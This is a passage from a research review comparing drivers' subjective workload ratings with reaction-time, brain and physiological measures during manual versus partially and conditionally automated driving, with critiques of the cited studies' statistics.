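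Stapel and colleagues compare their result with another road experiment, by Solís-Marcos, Ahlström and Kircher (2018). A little over twenty people drove a Volvo S90 manually and with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. Some owned the car and had used the system for an average of four and a half months, while others were new to it. As they drove, they did an additional task that needed both eyes and hands, in one condition at their own pace.

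Drivers scored lower on the task with Pilot Assist than without it. They answered about as many items in both modes, but got more of them wrong with the system on. They also looked at the task more often and for longer with the system on, so the errors probably didn't come from a lack of time to look at it. Solís-Marcos and colleagues concluded that the task interfered more with Level 2 driving than with manual driving.

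Accounts of the ratings in the study by Solís-Marcos and colleagues differ. Stapel and colleagues cite mental effort ratings of 79 per cent in manual driving and 67 per cent with automation. A 12-point fall together with more errors would be a second dissociation. But Vasta and Biondi list no difference in the overall NASA-TLX score, either across all drivers or within each experience group. In their abstract, Solís-Marcos and colleagues link lower mental demand to the self-paced condition but not to automation.

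All of these can be true at once, since a fall of 12 points on one of six scales lowers the raw average by only 2 points. In that case, the study shows a dissociation on the effort scale and an overall score that was insensitive. The study supports the Dutch result less strongly than the two effort figures suggest.

The side task also measures something different from the DRT. The DRT's tone leaves the eyes free, whereas the Volvo drivers had to look back and forth between the road, the side task and a dashboard that they checked more often when the system was on. These visual demands could cause errors even if the drivers had as much mental capacity as before.

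### Cases where the measures agree or stay flat

Automation sometimes lowers workload ratings and leads drivers to take on more side tasks. In 2016, Frederik Naujoks and colleagues tested 32 drivers in a Mercedes E-Class in congested traffic. According to Vasta and Biondi, the drivers rated their mental effort lower with automated speed and steering than when driving manually. Only drivers already familiar with adaptive cruise control took on more side tasks with the automation active, especially at low speeds. Stapel and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign of freed capacity.

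That is an association, at least for the practised drivers, and it comes from slow traffic, where a supervising driver has more time to correct a mistake. Naujoks and colleagues also used a different kind of measure, counting how much drivers chose to do. A driver may take on more tasks because the drive feels easy, whether or not they have capacity to spare, so the choice to text or press buttons resembles a rating more than a reaction time does.

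In a larger test on a Canadian highway, neither measure changed much. Biondi and Jajo, in *Human Factors Assessment of On-Road L2 Driving*, had 30 people with an average age of 22 drive a Tesla Model 3 for about 40 minutes by hand and 40 minutes with Autopilot. The DRT used a vibration on the arm. Reaction times averaged 551 milliseconds in manual driving and 541 with automation, a small difference in the opposite direction from the Dutch test. Drivers responded to 93.8 per cent of the vibrations in manual driving and 91.1 per cent with automation.

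The average of the six questionnaire scales, converted to a 0 to 100 range, is about 34 for manual driving and 31 for automated driving. This 3-point drop is close to the Dutch novices' 2.3 points and far from the owners' 22.9. The Canadian drivers had watched a one-minute video about the car and practised on a short loop before the test, so their experience of the system was closer to the novices' than to the owners'. Ratings for mental demand and effort fell slightly, while those for time pressure and frustration rose slightly.

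Biondi and Jajo judged these differences with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the number of times more likely the data are if the two conditions differ than if they do not, so 10 is strong support for a difference and 0.1 is strong support for none. The factor for reaction time was 0.33, so the data are three times more likely if automation has no effect. The factors for mental demand (0.57) and effort (0.80) were so close to 1 that they hardly favour either possibility. Only physical demand had a factor above 1, at 2.08, with drivers finding the automated drive physically easier. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against a large slowing of reactions and weak evidence about the ratings.

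The setting may explain part of the contrast with the Dutch result. Biondi and Jajo collected data outside peak hours on a road that carries about 25,000 vehicles a day, and told drivers to stay in one lane so that they would seldom have to overtake. These conditions were more like those on the quiet Dutch road, where reactions slowed by an average of 13 milliseconds, than those on the Amsterdam ring road. Although the two workload measures agreed, drivers looked away from the road for about 4 per cent of the manual drive and 8 per cent of the automated one.

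*Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) is the second study with both a questionnaire and what its researchers called a DRT. They divided 48 people with no experience of automated vehicles into four groups of 12. Each group drove in a simulator for an hour, by hand or with automation, on either a monotonous motorway or a varied route through towns, tunnels and bends. In their task, which differed from the standard DRT, a picture appeared at the side of the road about once a minute and the driver had to brake. Responses slower than two seconds counted as errors.

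Over the whole hour, neither the ratings nor the reaction times differed significantly between manual and automated driving. The two modes were also indistinguishable in the first ten minutes. Between minutes 30 and 40, however, drivers with automation took 1.77 seconds to brake, compared with 1.41 for manual drivers, and between minutes 50 and 60 they took 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.38. Drivers also stopped every ten minutes to complete the NASA-TLX, and none of its scales showed a difference between the modes. The ratings therefore did not reflect the slower reactions that sometimes occurred with automation from minute 30, and averaging over the hour hides this.

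The automated group was not slower from the first minute, as it would have been if drivers took longer to reach the brake because their feet were idle. The gap also disappeared between minutes 40 and 50 and then returned, which is hard to explain by tiredness that builds up steadily. Zhang and colleagues report identical test statistics for reaction time and accuracy, so at least one set is probably a copying error, and the exact significance levels are not very reliable.

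As in the Dutch experiment, drivers rated their mental load higher on the more demanding road, at about 5 out of 10 on the varied route and about 2 on the monotonous motorway. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the two roads, whereas they had in the Dutch experiment. The simulator task was a less sensitive measure, because with one picture a minute each driver made only about ten responses per block, compared with 72 in five minutes on the Dutch motorways.

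Road studies that used a DRT without a questionnaire cannot show a disagreement with ratings, but they do show whether the slowing recurs. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) tested 71 drivers in several Level 2 cars and found no difference in reaction times between the modes. A later road study of 30 drivers by Amy McDonnell and colleagues did find slower reactions at Level 2, according to Vasta and Biondi, but reactions became faster as the automated drive went on. Biondi and colleagues found no overall difference among 71 drivers in another road study, but reactions slowed more quickly over time with the system on.

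## Whether a slower reaction means more load or less

In the Dutch motorway result, the workload ratings and reaction times disagree only if slower button presses mean higher load. If drivers also slow down when they have too little to do, the owners' low workload ratings and slow presses could both come from an undemanding drive, and the two measures would agree.

### The spare-capacity argument

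Psychologists inferred load from a second task long before ISO standardised the DRT. According to *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, no other type of workload measurement has a longer history. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A driver's mental capacity is fixed.
2. Driving the car, or supervising it, takes part of that capacity.
3. The button task gets whatever is left over.
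4. The less is left over, the later the press.
5. So if drivers press later with automation on, supervising takes more capacity than driving.

In experiments, people who count backwards while driving press the button later, which shows that a heavier task can delay the press. Inferring a heavier task from a later press is safe only if nothing except the load has changed. A researcher can be fairly sure of this when adding a phone call to a manual drive. But switching on a Level 2 system relieves the driver of steering and speed control and adds monitoring, so the researcher cannot know beforehand whether the load went up or down.

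### Capacity may shrink when demand is low

In Kahneman's capacity model, which Stapel and colleagues follow, the upper limit of capacity varies with how energised a person is. Young and Stanton, in *Malleable attentional resources theory*, used this variation to explain why people perform badly when they have too little to do. In a companion paper, they propose that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a lighter task, so an underloaded driver has less capacity available when something happens.

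Suppose manual driving demands 60 units of a driver's 100-unit capacity. That leaves 40 units spare and a workload of 60 per cent. Automation then cuts the demand to 40 units, and the table shows the result for four possible capacities.

| Capacity with automation | Left for the button | Workload (demand ÷ capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40% |
| 85 | 45 | 47% |
| 75 | 35 | 53% |
| 60 | 20 | 67% |

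If the speed of the press depends on the number of units left over, a driver with 85 units of capacity presses faster than in manual driving, but not as fast as a driver whose capacity stayed at 100. At 75 units the driver presses more slowly than in manual driving, although the workload has fallen from 60 to 53 per cent. That driver could truthfully give a lower workload rating and still react late. At 60 units the workload is higher than in manual driving, even though the task is lighter. Whether a slow reaction means "more load" therefore depends on whether load means the demand of the task or the share of capacity it uses.

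Stapel and colleagues doubt that shrinking capacity can fully explain their result. For presses to slow, capacity must fall by more than demand did, which in this example means to below 80 units. Young and Stanton expected a smaller drop, so that spare capacity would still grow, but by less than demand fell. The objection is therefore fair against the theory as published, though it does not rule out a larger drop in capacity. The theory's deeper problem is that the DRT does not measure capacity separately, so a researcher can explain any reaction time by assuming whatever capacity fits it.

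### What is left for the button

Automation may free less mental capacity than it seems to. Stapel and colleagues cite the cognitive control hypothesis of Johan Engström and colleagues, which holds that mental load interferes only with tasks that a person has not yet made automatic, or with overriding a habit. Experienced drivers keep their lane and distance almost automatically, so a system that takes over these tasks frees very little capacity. The hypothesis would explain why reactions did not get faster with Autopilot, but it cannot explain why they got slower. For that, monitoring the system must itself take up capacity.

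The DRT itself takes up mental capacity, which complicates the idea that it only measures spare capacity. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (2021), in *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load*, found that doing the DRT widened people's pupils about as much as moving from an easy task to one that required holding and updating items in memory. Their workload ratings rose too. The Dutch drivers rated mental demand at 32.4 per cent before the DRT and 36.9 per cent after it. Stapel and colleagues report p = 0.027 for that rise, but the F value beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10.

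If the DRT adds the same load in manual and automated driving, its effect cancels out when the two are compared. But the effect may differ. A tone every four seconds gives a bored driver something to do, which could keep the driver more alert. The DRT would then hide some of the underload that researchers want to detect.

Drivers also choose how to divide their attention. The Dutch drivers had instructions to put the road first. A driver who does not trust the car may watch it more closely than safe supervision requires and press late as a result, so the delay would reflect how much attention the driver chose to give and not only what the task demanded.

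### Slow because there is too little to do

A driver can react slowly despite having spare capacity. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews how this might happen in partially automated cars. Active fatigue comes from long, hard work. Passive fatigue comes from long, easy work, because staying focused on a dull task still uses up attention. A bored driver may also think about something else, which leaves less attention for the road and for pressing the button. Passive fatigue and mind wandering can each produce a vigilance decrement. In classic laboratory tasks, most of that decline came in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levelled off.

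In *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* (2024), the human-factors researcher Francesco Biondi applies this to the DRT. Biondi uses the inverted-U curve, on which people perform best at a middling level of arousal and worse on either side, only as a visual aid. Drivers at either end of the curve can respond late. If a driver is talking on the phone in traffic, the researcher can safely assume the driver is overloaded, but if the driver is supervising an automated car, the response time alone doesn't show whether the driver is overloaded or underloaded.

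If underload slowed the owners' reactions, the Dutch data contain no conflict. The owners said that automated driving was easy, and their reactions would have slowed because it was so easy. The rating and the reaction time would both indicate low load, which makes them an association.

Researchers have interpreted the same pattern in opposite ways. Biondi describes four studies that found slower detection with automation. Two teams, including Biondi's own, attributed the slowing to low vigilance or drowsiness, and the other two attributed it to higher workload. Biondi's team took the slowing in its road study of 71 drivers as a sign of low workload, but a later review by Vasta and Biondi described the trend in that study and two others as "arguably indicating greater workload over time".

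Biondi recommends that researchers take the user and the task into account, and collect other evidence that could count against their favoured explanation, such as ratings or brain recordings. But here the deciding evidence has to be something other than ratings, because the dispute is over whether to believe them. If a low rating is enough to show that a slow press came from underload, then no driver who gives low ratings and reacts slowly can ever count as a dissociation.

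### How well underload fits the Dutch drives

Stapel and colleagues offer four replies to the underload explanation.

Stapel and colleagues' drivers did not report being sleepier with automation (p = 0.23), although the scale did pick up a difference between roads, with drivers rating themselves about 0.9 of a point sleepier on the quiet road than on the busy one. Stapel and colleagues add that drivers fighting off drowsiness should have reported more effort or mental demand, and did not. This reply shows that drivers were not nodding off, but a driver can be underloaded and inattentive while wide awake. The reply also relies on drivers' own reports of sleepiness and effort, while the paper concludes that drivers misjudge how much work supervising is. Drivers could be good at judging their sleepiness and bad at judging their workload, but that needs an argument.

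Each drive lasted ten minutes, with spoken questions halfway through. Stapel and colleagues concede that a vigilance decrement can develop in that time. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, cite reports of poor performance after only a few minutes of automated driving and propose underload as a cause separate from fatigue. The short drives therefore make exhaustion unlikely but don't rule out underload. A better reason to doubt that the drivers were bored is that they had company in the car and heard a tone every few seconds.

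Reactions did not slow significantly as the test went on. The trend was 0.1 milliseconds per tone (p = 0.645), or about 7 milliseconds over the 72 tones of one drive. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out drift as an explanation for the average slowing of 38 milliseconds, because the largest drift compatible with the p-value is between 20 and 55 milliseconds over the five minutes, depending on rounding. The DRT also started in the sixth minute of each drive, so the trend would miss any earlier decline. And if capacity shrinks as soon as demand drops, as Young and Stanton's theory allows, drivers would be slower throughout and no trend would appear.

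The slowing was greater on the busy road, where underload should be least likely. This is the most persuasive of the replies, even though the difference between the roads narrowly missed significance. The owners' results are clearer evidence against underload. If having too little to do had slowed them, they should have been slowest on the drive they rated easiest, which was the automated drive on the quiet road. Of the four drives, they reacted fastest on that one and slowest with automation on the busy road. A defender of the underload explanation could say that the owners' ratings were wrong, but then the ratings and reactions would no longer agree, and the explanation was attractive because they did.

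The reaction-time data come from only six owners, so they can't settle the question. But for short, attentive drives in traffic, the added load of monitoring fits the slower reactions better than underload does.

### What happens on longer drives

Ten attentive minutes say little about the second hour of a motorway trip, and on longer drives the evidence for underload is better.

Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2023), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, tested 71 people over about 160 minutes of driving in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. Across eight successive periods, reactions slowed more with automation on than with it off. If monitoring the automation had slowed reactions by a fixed amount, the gap would have been there from the first period.

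Zhang and colleagues found slower braking with automation only after the first half-hour of their simulator drives. Vasta and Biondi report that alpha activity in the brain also rose in the automated group after about 40 minutes. This is the kind of outside evidence Biondi asks for, and it favours the low-load explanation, because a driver straining to monitor the automation should show less alpha activity.

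Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared groups totalling 58 people, also for an hour in a simulator. According to the table in Vasta and Biondi's review, drivers using automation reacted faster than manual drivers in the first ten minutes and had smaller pupils, both of which suggest a lighter load. Over the whole hour, their reactions were no faster than manual drivers'. The review's discussion places the faster reactions late in the drive, but the table is more specific. If the table is right, automation freed some capacity at first, and the standard reading of the DRT held for those ten minutes.

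Workload ratings can also change with time. In a simulator experiment by Saxby and colleagues (2013), groups who drove for 10 or 30 minutes rated manual and automated driving alike. The automated group reported a lower workload than the manual group only after 50 minutes. Low ratings and slow reactions would therefore be most likely to occur together late in a drive, as the underload explanation predicts.

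Hazard detection is a more direct test than pressing a button, because spotting hazards is the supervising driver's main job, so a slow response can't be explained as sensible neglect of a side task. In 2018, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had 22 people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. As time passed, the drivers missed more hazards and responded more slowly. The experiment had no manual group, so it could not show that automation caused the decline. The same researchers added one in 2022, with 26 people. Manual drivers' performance held steady, while those with partial automation raised more false alarms over time and became worse at telling a dangerously stopped vehicle from a safely stopped one. Yet Vasta and Biondi list no difference between the two groups in overall NASA-TLX score.

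Other road data point towards higher load. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, tested 30 people who were new to Level 2 on two motorways near Salt Lake City, one straight and busy, the other winding through mountains. Each drive included about 200 vibrations over roughly 13 minutes of testing. The same people repeated the test after using the car for six to eight weeks.

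| Average reaction time (ms) | Manual | Automated | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, first session | 431 | 476 | 45 |
| Straight road, second session | 419 | 439 | 20 |
| Mountain road, first session | 435 | 483 | 48 |
| Mountain road, second session | 434 | 479 | 45 |

Reactions averaged 354 milliseconds in the parked car and 450 across all the driving. Under automation, reactions became faster between the two sessions, which were weeks apart, and mostly on the straight road. Vasta and Biondi's summary, that reactions sped up over time under automation, could suggest instead that drivers warmed up during the drive.

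These drivers reacted more slowly with automation, but nothing suggests that they were drowsy, since the sessions were too short for much fatigue and their alpha activity did not differ between the modes (p = 0.63). In *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) conclude from this experiment that partial automation put more load on drivers than manual driving did. The change between sessions also fits that reading, because reactions were faster in the second session, and they should have been slower if the slowness came from drivers growing complacent with familiarity. Strayer and colleagues interpret the faster reactions as drivers paying less attention to the road.

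The p-values in this experiment, many of them below 0.001, are too small. The statistical model allowed drivers to differ in their average reaction time but not in how much automation slowed their reactions, so the analysis overstates the strength of the evidence from tens of thousands of presses by 30 people. The slowing did appear on both roads and in both sessions, but in the first session it was almost the same on the two roads. The results therefore only partly support the idea that automation slows reactions most where driving is hardest.

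Two further studies examined fatigue. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (2023) covers the weeks in which Strayer's drivers commuted in the cars. Compared with drives that the researchers had asked them to do manually, automated drives did not produce the fatigue that online videos of sleeping drivers suggest. Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity*, found far more fatigue in a simulator at Level 3. After 50 minutes with nothing to do, 80 per cent of participants showed signs of sleepiness and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake. Participants' heart rates fell and they blinked more. Level 2 drivers who follow the instructions have more to do, so these figures are closer to a worst case for supervised driving.

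Even a clear decline in performance over time does not prove that the driver had too little to do. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (2025), people followed a moving target in a driving-like task and responded to some signals but not others for about 12 minutes. Their performance declined, and the decline began at different times on different measures, especially when signals came quickly. The results were consistent with too much load, too little load, and a growing sense that something else would be a better use of effort.

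### Observations that separate high load from low

The two readings do make different predictions, and four kinds of observation can tell them apart better than average reaction time can.

| Observation | If supervising adds load | If the driver has too little to do |
|---|---|---|
| Time course | Slower than manual from the first minutes | Level with manual or faster at first, then slower |
| Traffic | Slowed most on busy roads | Slowed most on empty roads |
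| Sleepiness | No rise in sleepiness, alpha activity or blinking | Often a rise, though an inattentive driver can be fully awake |
| Added memory task | Slower still | Faster, or slowed less than in manual driving |

Traffic is the most useful of the first three, because a researcher can vary it within one short session, before fatigue sets in. Studying time course requires drives of at least half an hour and a manual drive of equal length for comparison. The presence of sleepiness is stronger evidence than its absence.

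Researchers have mostly estimated the load behind a slower reaction by comparing it with the slowing caused by memory tasks. In the easiest version of the usual task, people repeat each digit as they hear it, which slows their reactions by 99 milliseconds according to the ISO standard. On that scale, moving from the quiet Dutch road to the busy one added as much load as the easy memory task adds to plain driving, and automation added less than half as much. But the conversion assumes that all slowing comes from load, so the result for automation would be the same if boredom had slowed the drivers by those 38 milliseconds.

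The same memory tasks could distinguish overload from underload if drivers did them while supervising the automation. A driver already working hard should respond more slowly with each harder version, whereas an underloaded driver should at first respond faster, because a little extra work moves them towards the middle of the inverted U. Coyne and colleagues found something similar for fatigue, which was lower when drivers did a memory task during automated driving than after the 50 empty minutes. Stapel and colleagues took their memory-task figures from other experiments, and Strayer and colleagues gave the tasks only in a parked car. A fuller test would have the same drivers do the DRT while driving manually and while supervising automation, on a busy road and an empty one, with no memory task, an easy one and a hard one.

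## Ratings compared with heart, skin, eye and brain signals

A driver may press a button slowly because they have too much to do or too little. Signals from the body might distinguish the two, because some react in opposite ways to strain and drowsiness. Ratings and signals agree in some of the studies that pair them, but in others only one of the two measures changes. The clearest disagreement depends on a brain response whose meaning researchers dispute.

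### Ratings and the brain's response to unexpected sounds

*From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) compared manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving. Thirty German drivers aged 22 to 64, none of whom had used an automated vehicle before, took a modified Volkswagen Golf round a two-kilometre loop on a former military airfield near Stuttgart. Each did three drives of about 17 minutes. They drove by hand in one and supervised the car at Level 2 in another. In the third they could relax, as at Level 3, unless the car asked them to take over, which it never did.

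The car drove the same route at the same speeds in both automated conditions. The only differences were the instructions and one staged fault in the Level 2 drive, when the car drifted slowly out of its lane after about seven minutes. Six drivers did not notice the drift.

During each drive, the drivers heard a sound through headphones about every one and a half seconds. Most were plain beeps, but one in seven was an unexpected noise such as laughter, a helicopter or an animal. Drivers could ignore all the sounds. The researchers averaged the brain's response to the 90 unexpected noises in each drive and subtracted its response to the most common beep. The P3a is the difference that remained about a third of a second after the sound. The researchers expected the P3a to be equal in manual and Level 2 driving and larger at Level 3, where drivers should have had attention to spare.

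| Average of 30 drivers | Manual | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 5.4 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Mental demand | 6.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
| Physical demand | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| P3a (microvolts) | 1.44 | 1.05 | 0.92 |

The ratings appear to be out of 20. In the raw TLX row, which averages the six scales, manual driving is 2.4 points above Level 3, but the paper reports a gap of 3.5. The 2.4 gap fits the reported effect size, so 3.5 is probably an error.

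Workload ratings were lower in Level 3 than in manual driving (p = 0.002), and the P3a was smaller (p = 0.011). If a smaller P3a means less spare attention, the two measures dissociate, with the brain response indicating higher load and the ratings lower load.

The comparison between manual driving and Level 2 is less clear. The P3a was smaller at Level 2 (p = 0.045), while the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.50). The two measures may still agree on a small increase in load, since a smaller P3a suggests higher load and the average rating was also slightly higher at Level 2. The difference in significance is only weak evidence that the ratings are insensitive, because the P3a result only just reached significance.

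### Less capacity or less interest

The usual explanation of a smaller P3a is that the main task leaves less capacity for processing the unexpected noise, as it does for pressing the button in the DRT. By this explanation, supervising the Golf used more capacity than steering it.

Figalová and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, and propose that drivers may withdraw attention from their surroundings on purpose. Drivers have less reason to listen for horns, sirens and tyre noise when the car is steering itself, so their brains may process sounds less thoroughly regardless of how much capacity is free. They cite a 2009 study by Rael Cahn and John Polich, in which experienced meditators showed smaller P3a responses to distracting sounds while meditating. Meditation does not obviously use more capacity, so a small P3a can come from a decision about what to attend to.

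Whether the smaller P3a conflicts with the low ratings depends on which account is correct. If drivers at Level 3 ignored the noises because nothing depended on them, the smaller P3a is not evidence about load, and there is no conflict.

The competition account does not easily explain the Level 3 result. Drivers at Level 3 had no task and rated the drive as easy, yet they had the smallest P3a of the three conditions. Something other than a task would have had to take up their capacity, and Figalová and colleagues mention the novelty of a first ride in an automated car as one possibility. The withdrawal account has a weakness too. Because the noises came through headphones and had nothing to do with the road in any condition, drivers would have had to pay less attention to sound in general. Figalová and colleagues conclude that their experiment cannot separate the two accounts.

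Earlier experiments found the opposite order. As Figalová and colleagues describe them, studies by Wester, Scheer, Van der Heiden and their colleagues between 2008 and 2021 found the largest P3a in a stationary vehicle, a smaller one in automated driving and the smallest in manual driving. That order fits competition well, since steering should take more capacity than sitting still. Figalová and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference:

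- The earlier studies used simulators, where drivers know that they cannot crash.
- People sitting in a stationary simulator may have been bored enough to welcome the noises as a distraction.
- Manual driving was routine for the Golf drivers, whereas automation was new to them.
- All these tasks may have been too easy for competition to matter much, so that other influences on the P3a showed through.

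The simulator cannot be the full explanation, because a 2017 simulator experiment by Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher found the same pattern as the test track. Twenty people did a sound-detection task during short spells of manual and partially automated driving. With automation, they rated mental demand lower, and their brain response to the sounds, a close relative of the P3a, was smaller. Solís-Marcos and colleagues attributed the smaller response to underload. On that interpretation, the ratings and the brain response both indicate low load, so the result is an association.

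The P3a responds to load when the driver's role stays the same. In a 2021 study, van der Heiden and colleagues found that the P3a shrank when people did a demanding mental task during automated driving. Both the P3a and the DRT are ambiguous when researchers compare manual with automated driving, because the driver's load and reasons for listening change together.

### Brain rhythms from the same drives

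*Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) covers 23 drivers and comes from the same test-track experiment as the longer, 30-driver paper. Both papers describe the same car, track, speeds, 17-minute drives and payment of 90 euros, and the longer paper cites the shorter one for the sleepiness results. The shorter paper's ratings therefore do not independently confirm those in the longer one.

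The study also measured brain rhythms, which agreed with the ratings. At Level 3, drivers had less theta activity than in manual driving (p = 0.010), a sign of lower load, and more alpha activity (p = 0.016), a sign of drowsiness or inattention. They also rated themselves about 0.8 points sleepier. Neither the rhythms nor the ratings differed significantly between manual driving and Level 2.

The conflict on the test track is partly between two brain measures from the same electrodes. When drivers moved from manual driving to Level 3, theta activity indicated lower load, while the P3a, on its usual reading, indicated higher load. The withdrawal account can explain both results, because drivers whose attention had drifted would show more alpha, less theta and a weaker P3a response to noises. The differences in theta and alpha were modest, however, at about 0.25 and 0.4 standard deviations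 respectively.

### Ratings that did not move while the body did

Radhakrishnan, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological indicators of driver workload during car-following scenarios and takeovers*, found the clearest case of workload ratings staying flat while physiological signals changed. They recruited 32 people for a study in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds and analysed data from 26, with 13 in each of two groups. Everyone followed another car along an urban road, sometimes driving manually and sometimes with automation. During automation, one group watched the road, as at Level 2. The other played a touchscreen game, as Level 3 allows, finding the one upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16. Drivers rated their workload aloud from 1 to 10 about halfway through each stretch of driving.

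Radhakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *A Psychophysiological Insight into Driver State During Highly Automated Driving* (2022), includes the experiment and compares manual with automated driving for each group.

| Measure | Group watching the road | Group playing the game |
|---|---|---|
| RMSSD | no reliable change (p = 0.72) | lower in automation (p = 0.001) |
| Heart rate | no reliable change (p = 0.55) | higher in automation (p = 0.002) |
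| Breathing rate | higher in manual driving (p = 0.030) | higher in automation (p = 0.001) |
| Skin responses per minute | no reliable change (p = 0.80) | higher in automation (p = 0.026) |
| Workload rating | no reliable change (p = 0.53) | no reliable change (p = 0.85) |

In the group that watched the road, almost none of the measures changed, so ratings and signals showed no disagreement except in breathing. In the group that played the game, all four signals indicated a higher load than in manual driving, but the ratings hardly changed, so they were insensitive to the difference.

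The difference between the measures in the game group is probably real. The test statistics imply that heart rate rose by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the ratings changed by less than 0.1. If the errors are independent, this difference is a little over twice its standard error. But a faulty voice recorder and one outlying driver left only ten sets of ratings in this comparison, so the two figures don't come from exactly the same drivers.

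The gap could have arisen even if drivers judged their load correctly. The game involved reaching and tapping, and drivers believed they would win an extra £5 for beating a target score, so movement and excitement could have raised their heart rate. Some drivers may also have taken "workload" to mean the work of driving, and they were not driving.

Ratings and skin responses agreed better when something sudden happened. After a takeover request, drivers half a second behind the car in front rated their workload higher than those one and a half seconds behind (p = 0.033). They also had more skin responses, though this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Radhakrishnan did not analyse heart measures for these moments because the takeovers lasted only 15 to 20 seconds, too short for a reliable figure. Radhakrishnan reports that pupil size followed a broadly similar pattern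 to the heart and skin measures.

### When ratings and heart rate fall together

In *Acclimatizing to automation* (Heikoop, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), nine employees of a car company followed a lead car along British motorways in a Tesla with Autopilot, for about half an hour in each direction. All nine had advanced driver training but were new to Autopilot. Between the outward and return drives, the average raw TLX score fell from 21 to 16 out of 100, heart rate fell from 71.1 to 66.4 beats per minute, and a measure of heart rate variability rose slightly. All three changes indicate lower load, so the ratings and heart measures agreed on average.

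Individual drivers' ratings and heart rates agree less well. Both fell in only five of the nine drivers. Across the nine, the correlation between change in rating and change in heart rate is about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that small. One driver's heart rate fell by nine beats a minute while the rating stayed at 14.

The agreement may also have little to do with automation. Heikoop and colleagues had no manual driving condition, and they cite studies of ordinary driving in which heart rate also fell during the drive. A person who sits still for an hour and gets used to electrodes, a strange car and an observer in the back seat will usually calm down. In two earlier simulator experiments by the same team, with 22 and 33 people and three 40-minute drives each, heart rate fell over time while ratings stayed about the same. These results are insensitivities, since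 only one of the two measures changed. Heikoop and colleagues consider the five-point drop in ratings on the motorway so small that they describe those ratings as roughly constant too when they compare the three experiments.

Ratings agree more clearly with physiological signals for sleepiness, as in the Level 3 simulator study by Coyne and colleagues, but a sleepy driver's workload can be low or high.

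### Strong evidence of no difference, without ratings

The largest road study with heart measures did not collect workload ratings, so it cannot show whether the two agree. Lohani and colleagues gave their 71 drivers only a questionnaire about their experience of automation, with no equivalent for manual driving. Drivers agreed that they could relax with the system on and disagreed that it made travelling boring. Their average answer on whether it reduced the stress of driving did not differ significantly from the midpoint (p = 0.067). These answers are compatible with flat body signals, but they do not measure workload.

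Heart signals barely changed. Compared with the first two minutes of each drive, heart rate rose by about half a beat per minute in both manual and automated driving. RMSSD fell by 0.8 milliseconds in manual driving and 1.4 with automation (p = 0.19). The Bayes factors for heart rate, RMSSD and reaction time were between 0.0002 and 0.0004, which Lohani and colleagues call extreme evidence that automation made no difference.

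These Bayes factors exaggerate how much the study rules out. They compare a model without automation to one in which automation can have a different effect in each of the eight combinations of car and age group. The second model has eight extra parameters, and a Bayes factor penalises each one that doesn't improve the fit enough. It could therefore favour the simpler model even if automation had a small average effect. Reaction times, for example, were slower with automation in seven of the eight combinations, by about 14 milliseconds on average. Given the reported p-value of 0.10, the data are compatible with anything from no slowing to about 30 milliseconds.

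If drivers already had the automation on during the two-minute baseline, subtracting that baseline would remove any effect the automation had from the start and leave only what developed later.

### Less load with an extra task

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study to combine these measures, found agreement in an unexpected direction. Its 38 drivers sat in a simulator that drove itself until a spoken message asked them to take over because a pedestrian had stepped into the road or a crashed car blocked a lane. Before the request, drivers had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item with the one two places earlier. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rhythm and blood flow at the front of the brain, and drivers completed the NASA-TLX after every takeover.

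Drivers rated mental demand, effort and frustration each a little over one point lower with the memory task than with no task, although an extra task should raise the load. The no-task ratings were between 3 and 4. Drivers also had fewer skin responses with the memory task, and less oxygen-carrying blood at the front of the brain in two of the four conditions with a task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car while waiting for something to go wrong is itself demanding, and that a task gives the mind something definite to do. They add that drivers who expected a takeover may have neglected the extra task.

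The skin results are weaker evidence of this agreement than they appear. The total number of skin responses fell from about 4.9 to 2.0 with the memory task, but the number per minute did not change significantly (p = 0.56). The recordings with a task must therefore have been shorter, which would reduce the total at any level of load. The average level of skin conductance did not change either. Without the skin results, the remaining evidence for an association is the ratings and a patchy change in blood flow.

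The ratings were also insensitive to a clear difference in driving behaviour. Drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to deal with the crashed car, and their speed varied more with the pedestrian, but their ratings did not differ reliably between the two hazards. The pedestrian always came earlier in the experiment, so some of the difference in driving may reflect practice.

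The study by Azimi and colleagues also had no manual driving condition, so it cannot show whether supervising automation is harder than driving. It does show that automation with no other task is a poor zero-workload baseline.

### What else changes a signal

Many things besides mental load change these signals, and some of them differ systematically between manual and automated driving.

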